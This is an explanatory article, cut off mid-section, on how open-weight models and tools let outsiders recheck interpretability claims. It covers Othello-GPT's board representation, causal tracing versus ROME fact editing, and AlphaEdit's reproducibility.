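# How Cheap Replication on Open Models Has Tested Interpretability Claims

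## What open models and open tools let an outsider check

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its output by examining what happens inside it. A typical finding is that certain layers hold the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, or that a network keeps a record of the game board. To test such a finding, a researcher needs the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes on a particular input. Companies that sell access to a model through a chat window usually keep both private. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, so an outsider can recheck a claim by rerunning the original code or trying the same idea on another model.

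### How a transformer passes information along

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that runs on a laptop, each vector has 768 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to them. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream.

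Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads bring in information from earlier token positions. MLP layers process each position separately: they project the vector up into a larger space, apply a nonlinear function and project the result back down. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write one layer *l* at position *t* as two additions:

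$$x_t^{mid} = x_t^{l} + \sum_{h} Att_l^h(x_t^{l}), \qquad x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{mid} + MLP_l(x_t^{mid})$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model makes its prediction at the position of the word "in". That word alone doesn't indicate Paris, so the information must have come from earlier positions, and attention heads are the only route between positions. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can split any linear function of it into one contribution per component and trace where a piece of information came from. This works only if the model stores the information linearly, as a direction in the space of activations. Many of the field's tools rely on the hope that models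 store information this way.

### Patching and ablation

A model may not use the information that researchers find in an activation, so they test this by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes.

Activation patching tests where a model carries a piece of information by copying activations from one run into another. For example, an experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", where Rome should score above Paris. The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen layer replaces the vector at the word "in" with the one stored from the Eiffel run, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If Paris now scores above Rome, the copied vector carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer. If Rome stays ahead, the information had probably not yet reached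 that position at that layer, or the later layers retrieved it again from the word "Colosseum". Repeating the swap at every layer and position maps where the information travels.

The choice of outcome measure matters even in an experiment this small. In an example from the documentation for the software library nnsight, GPT-2 continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "the middle of". The difference between the "Paris" and "Rome" logits can show a change even when neither word is the model's top prediction, whereas someone who looked only for "Paris" in the output would conclude that nothing had happened.

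Ablation removes the information in an activation to test whether the model's answer gets worse. The experimenter has to overwrite the activation with something, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the usual replacements. Zeros are the simplest, but zero is an arbitrary value that the model may never produce. Adding random noise to the input has a similar drawback, since both methods can push the model into states far from normal operation. The experimenter can also use an average over many prompts or the value from one other prompt, which amounts to patching used for removal. These two methods remove only the information that varies between prompts. Replacing the Eiffel Tower's activation with the Colosseum's removes the information about which landmark the sentence names, but keeps the information that the answer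 should be a place. Zeros remove both. Two researchers who report ablating the same attention head may therefore have run different experiments.

A researcher can damage a component in a normal run to test whether the model's answer depends on it, or restore the component in a damaged run to test whether that is enough to bring the answer back. Causal tracing, a well-known method for locating facts, is a test of the second kind, in which the experimenter damages the run by adding noise to the input.

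### What a download adds to a chat window

Someone using a chat interface can ask a model why it answered "Paris" but can't check the explanation against the model's computation. With the weights on disk, the same user can store activations for thousands of prompts, overwrite any of them, compute gradients, change the weights, and repeat the experiment on an untrained copy as a control. The downloaded copy also stays the same from month to month, which a commercial service does not guarantee.

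Some developers publish more than the finished model. The Pythia models come with snapshots from many points in training, and for several sizes, the developers repeated the training from nine random starting points. But when a claim is about a closed model, an outsider can only look for the same thing in an open one. A negative result could then mean that the claim is wrong or that the two models differ.

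Free software has removed much of the remaining labour. TransformerLens is a Python library for reading and changing activations under uniform names. Until recently, its maintainers had to rewrite every new model design inside the library, which was slow and could introduce small differences from the original. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes the April 2026 version, which instead wraps the original model code and supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Earlier versions adjusted the weights on loading by default, but the new one leaves them raw unless the user switches on a compatibility mode, so anyone repeating old work can get different internal values from the same model.

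NNsight does a similar job for any model written in PyTorch, the standard framework. In its current examples, a single line of code sets a layer's output to zero. The same code can run on a remote service called NDIF. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents the pair as a way to share hardware and models that few academic groups could host. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, among the available models. *vLLM-Lens*, a newer tool for very large open models, is somewhat less flexible than the alternatives, but 8 to 44 times faster on a single graphics processor in its developers' own benchmark. The more specialised AutoCircuit, which Miller and colleagues released with their 2024 paper, collects fast implementations of methods for finding and testing circuits, which are subsets of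 a model's components that supposedly carry out one task.

Other groups publish tools they have already trained, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders. An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. A transcoder does something similar for the step from a layer's input to its output. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind, quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, says the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters in total. Outsiders can download the results for free and use them to check claims without repeating that work. The same team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research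 on such tools a lower priority, so the supply of new collections may depend more on others.

The website Neuronpedia makes many of these collections available in a browser. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, announced the release of its code and four terabytes of data. By October 2026 visitors could search more than 50 million features and steer a model, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations to change the output. The site also draws circuit graphs with circuit-tracer, a library that Anthropic opened to the public. Neuronpedia reports that the library is no longer limited to a short list of models. In April 2026 Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, put the price of getting started in interpretability at "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". They maintain the tools, so they have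 an interest in saying this, but they also cite a volunteer who used software that runs on a MacBook to produce a draft replication, on six open models, of an Anthropic paper about emotion concepts.

### Kinds of recheck and ways to fail

Suppose a hypothetical paper reports that patching layer 6 of a model changes its answer from one landmark's city to the other's, such as from Rome to Paris, for 80% of landmark pairs. The paper concludes that layer 6 is where the model stores locations. A sceptic's most basic check is to rerun the paper's code. If the code is public and complete, this will normally reproduce the 80%. That rules out a misreported figure but little else, because the rerun also repeats any mistake in the code.

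Reimplementing an experiment from its written description takes longer than rerunning the original code, but it is much more likely to expose a bug or an odd default, because the second team has to make every decision and write every step itself. If the results disagree, the team still has to find out why, since the error may be in the new code.

A sceptic can also rerun the experiment with one choice changed, such as the layer, the value used for ablation, the outcome measure or the labels. This is often the informative test that takes the least work. If patching layer 5 or layer 9 also gives 80%, the original figure is still correct, but it is no longer evidence that layer 6 is special.

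The remaining option is to test the claim on a new model or a new set of prompts. The sceptic must first decide what would count as the same finding. The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 3 of layer 2 to do the same job in two separately trained models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which components of two models might correspond: they perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other components in a similar way, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights. He tested depth and timing on attention heads that look back at the immediately preceding token, using four sizes of Pythia model with nine random starts each, on a 2022 Mac laptop. The behaviour emerged after roughly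 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, very consistently across starts and sizes. The location of the heads varied much more. A claim about when such heads form would therefore have passed this transfer test, while a claim about their exact location would have fared worse.

The invented landmark claim could fail in three main ways. A second team might get a different number, such as 40%. It might get the same number but find that several layers do equally well, so "stored in layer 6" no longer follows. Or the result might hold for this model and these landmarks but fail on a different model or a reworded prompt, which would mean the claim was too broad. A reader should distrust whatever depends on a wrong number, but if only the conclusion is wrong, the measurement may still be sound and open to another interpretation.

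### The board inside Othello-GPT

Research on a small network that plays the board game Othello produced a measurement that held up, though its interpretation did not. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so one move can change the colour of squares far away. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random but legal games. The network saw only lists of moves and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. When the researchers cut a quarter of the game tree from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

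Li and colleagues then asked whether the network computes the state of the board, which it is never given. They trained probes, small classifiers that use the network's activations to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. A linear probe, softmax(*Wx*), reads directions in the activations with one matrix multiplication. Its error rate never fell below 20%, and its best on an untrained network was about 27%. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer, softmax(*W*₁ReLU(*W*₂*x*)), reached an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network, compared with about 25% on the untrained one.

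They also tested whether the network uses the board information that the probe reads. They used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed a board with one square changed, and the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. They concluded that the network holds a board representation that affects its moves, and that this representation does not have a simple linear form. The second conclusion was a problem for methods that look for directions in the activations.

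Neel Nanda went back to the same network in 2023 in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. He accepted that the board representation was real but distrusted the method used to find it, because gradient descent and nonlinear probes are powerful enough to mislead. He began by using activation patching and looking at individual neurons, and noticed that some fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 responded to "D1 white and E2 black" on odd moves and to the reverse colours on even moves. That makes sense if the network records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. The network has to predict moves for both sides, and swapping the colour of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's.

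The arithmetic explains why the earlier linear probes did so badly. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *s* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when the product *ms* is +1. A linear probe can add multiples of *m* and *s* but cannot multiply them, and across a mixture of black and white turns the sum is almost useless for predicting the product. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, and Nanda guessed that the nonlinear probe had done this. The explanation also fits the size of the original error. Li and colleagues note that always answering "empty" is wrong on about 47% of squares, so about 47% of squares hold a disc. A probe that recognised empty squares perfectly and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on about 23.5% of squares, close to the linear probes'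 error rate.

Nanda trained a linear probe on black's turns only and found it nearly perfect. It also worked fairly well on white's turns once he swapped its labels. Reversing a square's coordinate along the probe's direction changed the network's moves as expected in the first cases he tried. He called this the weakest part of the work because he had to adjust the strength of the edit by hand and had only case studies. He also acknowledged that his probes skipped the first and last five moves of each game, which made the task easier than the original one. The core results took him about 20 hours over two and a half days, not counting the write-up, and he said Kenneth Li's release of the weights, data and code made the project possible.

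A few months later, Nanda and colleagues systematically compared the old and new probes on Li's network. One of his co-authors, Martin Wattenberg, had also worked on the original paper and, by Nanda's account, had expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

| Probe | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, black / white / empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black / white / empty | 98.7% |
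| Linear, mine / yours / empty | 99.6% |

The linear black-and-white probe did slightly worse than in the original paper, so the poor result was not a quirk of the first team's training. In 1,000 test cases, the researchers flipped a disc by adding the probe's direction to the residual stream. The predicted moves then contained an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), also reported linear board representations that influence the next move.

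Nanda and colleagues say that their results do not contradict Li's, which is generous, because one of Li's two conclusions was wrong. Linear probes for black and white had failed, and Li and colleagues inferred that the representation was not linear. Changing the labels was enough to expose the error. The measurements held up, and so did the main conclusion, that the network computes the board and uses it, which now rests on simpler evidence.

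The corrected claim is still narrow. Nanda called any extension from Othello to language models speculative, because Othello has exact rules and a single board state that determines which moves are legal. Even within Othello, the board does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move onward, the correct set of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. They suspect that the network has simpler shortcuts for the end of the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the board in late positions still changed the predictions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the shortcuts seem to work alongside the board computation.

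## Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

The Othello researchers changed the network's moves by editing its internal representation of the board, which showed that the network uses that representation. Other researchers have also used edits as evidence of where a model stores a fact. If a certain layer holds the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, rewriting that layer should be a good way to make the model say it is in Paris, and a successful rewrite looks like evidence that the fact was there.

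Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, made an influential argument that locating a fact shows where to edit it. They traced facts to MLP layers in the early-to-middle part of GPT models, then built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which edits a fact by changing one of those layers. ROME works, and Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether it works because the tracing found the right place. They used the same tracing method and also measured how successful an edit to the same fact was at the same layer.

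### Causal tracing, step by step

Causal tracing runs a model on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", under three conditions. In the clean run, the experimenter stores every activation and records the probability of the correct answer, "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer, so the model can no longer identify the landmark. The third run keeps the noise but restores the clean activation at one token and one layer, to see whether "Seattle" becomes likely again. The experimenter repeats the third run for every combination of token and layer.

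Hase and colleagues put the result on a scale from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery):

$$\text{fractional tracing effect} = \frac{p_{restored} - p_{noised}}{p_{clean} - p_{noised}}$$

In their Space Needle example, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the noised run. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.462, a figure made up for illustration, the effect would be (0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.461 / 0.922 = 0.5.

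Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and measured effects as differences in probability. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLP contributions peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. A second group of strong effects appeared in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, because the model is about to answer there.

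A further experiment tied the early effects to the MLP layers. Meng and colleagues restored a clean activation as before, but froze the MLP layers at that token in their noised state so they could not respond to it. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, so those activations normally help through the MLP layers above them. Freezing attention did not have this effect. They proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model take in the subject and add stored facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

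### Rewriting a fact with ROME

An MLP layer's up-projection and nonlinearity turn the incoming vector into a pattern of neuron activity. Meng and colleagues treat this pattern as a key and the down-projection matrix *W* as a memory that returns a value for each key. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key that represents the Space Needle and a value that leads the model to output "Paris".

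For the key, *k*\*, it averages the neuron activity at the last token of the name over about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle". For the value, *v*\*, it searches by gradient descent for an MLP output that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". It then changes the matrix in one step:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

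Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* cancels the denominator and leaves exactly *v*\*. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it limits the disturbance to other memories. The change is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

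To test ROME, the group built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each pair a true fact with a false replacement. Each record also has reworded prompts, whose answers should change with the edit, and prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not. On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more likely than the true one in 100.0% of cases and for 96.4% of reworded prompts, while the true answer remained more likely for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also scored 100.0% on the edited facts, but it scored 87.9% on reworded prompts and 40.4% on similar subjects.

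Meng and colleagues then applied ROME at many combinations of layer and token. On average, edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in middle layers, and they carried over best to reworded prompts at layer 18. The strongest effects in tracing had been close to the same place, and the researchers took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there.

### The same comparison, fact by fact

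Two averages can peak at the same depth even if they are unrelated for individual facts. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, then editing layer 6 should work better for facts that trace to layer 6 than for facts that trace elsewhere. Hase and colleagues had reason to doubt this, because edits to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, worked even when facts traced to layers that were not edited. ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but many of its facts traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

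They took a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was some knowledge to locate. They computed the fractional tracing effect at each layer, restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and taking the largest effect at any token. They also edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and measured success with a rewrite score:

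$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{after} - p_{before}}{1 - p_{before}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the new, false answer. If a hypothetical edit raised *p* from 0.02 to 0.90, the score would be 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90.

The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default in GPT-J. Facts that traced more strongly to that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers.

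Hase and colleagues also pooled all layers and used linear regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each piece of information could predict. This share, called R², runs from 0 to 1.

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | R² |
|---|---|
| Which layer the researchers edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Someone who already knows which layer an edit targets therefore gains almost nothing by also looking at the trace.

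These numbers make tracing look somewhat worse than it is. Nearly every edit outside the last layer succeeded, which left little variation in the rewrite score for any map of where facts are to predict. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other tested layer except the last. The regression's published errors imply that edits at the last layer failed almost completely, so most of the 0.947 comes from the difference between the last layer and all the others.

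But tracing did little better on scores with more room to vary. For reworded prompts, the layer alone gave an R² of 0.279, and adding the trace raised it to 0.303. For similar subjects, whose answers should stay the same, adding the trace raised R² from 0.011 to 0.015.

The result also held on GPT-2 XL, the model Meng and colleagues had traced, and on ZSRE, a set of ordinary questions. Locating facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them under noise led to the same conclusion. So did using the original, unscaled measures, which gave a correlation of −0.006 at layer 6.

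One objection is that a model may spread each fact over so many layers that an edit at any layer would change part of it. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. Adding the trace raised R² from 0.927 to 0.929.

These experiments all ran on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory. Editing the 652 facts across layers took about eight hours per method, and tracing them took about twelve. Meng and colleagues had published their code and the CounterFact dataset, so the recheck needed no new data or model.

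### Making the edit more like the trace

Perhaps the two measures disagreed because they concern different tasks. Tracing restores a true answer after noise is added to the prompt, whereas ROME inserts a false answer into a clean prompt. Hase and colleagues devised four other editing problems to make the tasks more alike, and tried each with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column below gives the largest increase in R² from tracing across the four methods.

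| Editing problem | What the edit should do | Most added by the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original) | Replace "Spain" with "Sweden" | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Replace "Spain" with the model's answer under noise | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Produce "Spain" although noise hides the subject | 0.032 |

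Fact forcing has little practical use, but it matches tracing most closely because it uses the same noised input and the same target. When the researchers fine-tuned the model, it was also the only problem where the trace helped noticeably. With five layers fine-tuned together, adding the trace raised R² from 0.634 to 0.666. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the trace to choose one.

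The weak result for erasure is the most surprising, because knowing where a fact is stored ought to help someone remove it, even if it might not help them write a new one.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

The tracing measurements held up in this recheck, and so did ROME as an editing tool. But the conclusion that Meng and colleagues drew from combining the two does not follow, because a successful edit where a trace is strong does not confirm that the fact was there.

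Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with showing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. In their view, tracing helps find where a model carries information while it runs, which is a different question from where an edit best changes the model's output.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* sums up its explanation as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because the residual stream is a sum, a strong enough addition at one layer may override the contributions of five or ten others. ROME is well suited to this because it optimizes *v*\* directly for the final answer and can use any vector that produces it from the chosen layer.

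The explanation is close to the conjecture that Meng and colleagues had made about the middle layers. That conjecture weakens their own confirmation, because if any middle layer could hold the fact, a successful edit to one of them is little evidence of where the fact was before.

Hase and colleagues also raise a difficulty for their own explanation. Later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where a fact enters the residual stream. The two teams disagree about the effect of rearranging layers, though both cite 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues. Meng's team cites it for the finding that layers can be swapped with little effect, and Hase's team for the finding that they can't be swapped arbitrarily. Hase and colleagues left the difficulty to future research.

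Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the criticism beyond tracing and facts. To compare locations, they searched for the best possible edit at each one, using methods adapted from language model alignment. In their example, editing seemed to strongly support one location, but the best edits at randomly chosen locations could be as effective as aligning the whole model. They concluded that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour. Researchers therefore need to try random locations before they count a successful edit as support, although one example can't show how often this problem occurs.

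### Choosing a layer in newer models

Hase and colleagues warned that their results might not extend beyond short English prompts or to models larger than GPT-J. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested two larger models, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, along with GPT-2 XL. Using a more stable version of ROME, they edited each fact at every layer to find the best layer for that fact, and compared this with using one fixed layer for a whole dataset. The fixed layer was nearly as good. On CounterFact, it succeeded on at least 98.7% of rewrites in all three models, compared with 100% for the best layer per fact.

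WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, proved harder and separated the methods more clearly:

| Layer choice, WikiBio rewrite accuracy | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 0.890 | 0.930 |
| One fixed layer | 0.826 | 0.854 |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 0.689 | 0.682 |

Datta and colleagues chose the fixed layer using the same data they tested it on, which inflates its score, although they report that layers chosen on separate data also worked well. Their result agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that the success of an edit depends on which layer is edited, not on what the trace shows.

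Measurements inside a model can still help decide where to edit. Datta and colleagues also propose a method that uses gradients for both the old answer and the new one, and it outperformed tracing in their tests. This method measures something much closer to the edit itself, since tracing doesn't use the new answer.

Tracing scores and editing success may still line up well on average in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models, LLaDA and Dream, that generate text by filling in masked words. Across groups of layers, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where editing kept working in layers with lower tracing scores. Two other ways of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models, so a faulty trace can't explain the difference. The 0.98 correlation does not contradict Hase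 and colleagues, because it compares averages for groups of layers, much as Meng and colleagues did, and does not measure the relationship for individual facts.

The layer a fact traces to may change with the wording of the prompt. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such edits, "Paris" traced to layer 12, 16 or 20 across different prompts about the Eiffel Tower. For the Space Needle, "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" led to layer 14 and "The Space Needle is located in downtown" to layer 18. These are only a few cases, and some of the Eiffel Tower prompts differ in meaning as well as wording. Still, picking one layer to edit for each fact would require traces that lead to the same layer when the prompt is reworded.

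Researchers still choose layers by tracing. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, traces six model configurations and edits the six adjacent layers with the largest combined effect in each. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced causal tracing on Gemma-2-2B and chose layers 3 to 10. It also tested that choice directly by running MEMIT on eight candidate ranges with the same 1,000 CounterFact records.

Choosing layers by tracing can also work better than a crude default, such as editing the last three layers. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two on Gemma 3 and reports 94.77% reliability for edits to the last three layers and 95.22% for edits to layers chosen by tracing. With tracing, one of the two generalisation scores rose more, from 70.90 to 75.01, but one of the two scores for leaving other knowledge alone fell from 19.83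 to 17.43.

### Looking for the lookup instead of the output

The strongest case that location matters comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which changed both how facts are located and how success is tested. It builds on earlier evidence that models recall a fact in two stages. Given an athlete's name, certain MLP layers first look up the sport and add it to the name's vector. Other components later extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

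Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the output, so Guo and colleagues expected components in the extraction stage to score higher. An edit there could change the answer to one kind of question but leave the old knowledge upstream, where another kind of question could still elicit it.

They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using CounterFact and a dataset that gives the sports of 1,567 athletes. To find the lookup stage for the athletes, they trained probes to read the sport from each layer's activations and picked the layers where accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so for that dataset they traced which MLP layers fed the extraction components. They then fine-tuned only selected parts of the model, chosen using the lookup stage, causal tracing or random selection, with the same number of parameters in each case.

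When the task was to change the sports of particular athletes, edits to the lookup layers carried over to multiple-choice questions much better than edits to the other selections, by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new answer. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the original answers for half of the changed facts, to see whether the other half would come back. Up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information returned after edits guided by tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. After the tracing-guided edits, probes could also still recover the old sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy.

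Guo and colleagues describe the relationship between location and editing as "more nuanced" than Hase and colleagues had argued. But the two teams agree that edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than updating the entire model, and sometimes did worse.

The advantage of the lookup layers also varied by task. When the goal was to reassign every athlete in a sport, most selections performed about equally. The retraining test was informative only for the edits to particular athletes, since the old answers came back too easily or hardly at all in the other tasks. Still, the lookup layers outperformed a matched random selection, which is the control that Wang and Veitch showed to be necessary. This is good evidence that location can affect how thoroughly an edit works, even if an edit at any of many locations can change one answer.

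Methods for locating facts in an ordinary language model are hard to grade because nobody knows where the model keeps them. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, point out that checking one method against another shows only whether they agree. They therefore chose the location in advance. They continued the training of two open OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on personal details of 1,200 invented people in six groups. Text about each group could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. The researchers then used unlearning methods, which are meant to make a model forget something, to try to remove the details of some groups and keep the rest.

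The leading methods stopped the models from giving out the details but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could still recover the details. A simple gradient method that was given the true location erased them far more robustly. This shows that a correct location would be useful, but not that anyone can find one in an ordinary model, where training can spread a fact over any weights and may not keep it in a separate set.

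### Rerunning AlphaEdit

One of the newer methods, AlphaEdit, keeps the locating step of ROME and MEMIT and tries to make the edit itself safer. Fang and colleagues, who introduced it in 2025, collect keys for knowledge that should stay the same in a matrix *K*₀. They then restrict the change to directions that those keys do not use. With a projection *P* chosen so that *PK*₀ = 0, any change Δ gives

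$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and the layer returns the same values for the protected keys as before. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and it helps with the intended knowledge only if the locating step found the right keys in the first place.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the official code on the three original models, with 2,000 edits to each, and replicated the main results. On CounterFact, Llama3-8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.25% of cases (98.90% in the original paper), and GPT-J did so in 99.80% (99.75% in the original). They did not compare layers, so these scores don't show whether tracing had picked the right ones.

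The measures of generated text did not match the published results. For Llama3-8B, the score for consistency with the edited fact was 3.44 instead of 32.40. Suresh and Hariharan suspected a function in the released code that seems to mishandle prompts of different lengths. Replacing it brought the unedited models' scores closer to the published ones, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. They could not tell whether another bug or the editing itself was responsible. The high success rates don't rule out either explanation, because they are based only on comparing the probabilities of two answers, and a model could pass that test while writing nonsense.

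They also tried five newer models. AlphaEdit reached 99.80% on Qwen2.5-3B and more than 91% on two small Llama 3.2 models, but only 48.85% on Phi-3 and 45.25% on Gemma-2-2B. The Phi-3 result is probably weak evidence about AlphaEdit, because the unedited model already preferred the false answer in 46.35% of cases and gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about the same probability. This looks more like a fault in the test set-up than a failed edit. The Gemma result is better evidence, because the unedited model behaved sensibly once the researchers had corrected a tokenisation error. They suspect that a normalisation step after Gemma's MLP layers distorts the edit, but they did not test this by changing the step.

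The original paper stopped at 3,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan went up to 10,000. The table shows how often each model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one on CounterFact.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.20% | 97.45% | 48.24% | 47.51% |
| Llama3-8B | 7.80% | 99.25% | 49.02% | 69.35% |
| GPT2-XL | 22.10% | 99.50% | 49.22% | 48.48% |
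| GPT-J | 15.70% | 99.80% | 48.28% | 97.83% |

Random guessing would score near 50%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the model may run out of unused directions at around 5,000 edits. That does not easily explain why four different models scored within one percentage point of each other, or why GPT-J recovered almost completely after another 5,000 edits. They leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

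The damage to general ability is easier to believe because it appears on separate tests. Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its reading comprehension also collapsed. The damage can begin much earlier. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), 1,000 AlphaEdit edits cut a model's MMLU accuracy from 0.6275 to 0.2750, while the same number of MEMIT edits left it between 0.5725 and 0.6100. AlphaEdit's core numbers were reproducible, but its protection was more limited than the original tests suggested.

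## When patching a direction creates the effect it seems to find

Hase and colleagues found that edits often succeed in layers where tracing does not suggest the fact is stored, but they could explain this only loosely. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) gave a more exact explanation in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which studied a finer kind of activation patching that swaps the information along a single direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. They constructed cases in which such a patch changes the output as intended even though the model does not normally use that direction. In January 2024, the Stanford group that developed the method they had tested replied that these cases should not be called "illusions".

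### Patching one direction

Swapping an MLP layer's whole activation can show that the layer carries some information, but not what form the information takes. If models store features as directions, as Othello-GPT does with its board, an experimenter can try to swap just one direction. Let *h_t* be the activation on the target prompt, *h_s* the activation on the source prompt, and *v* a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

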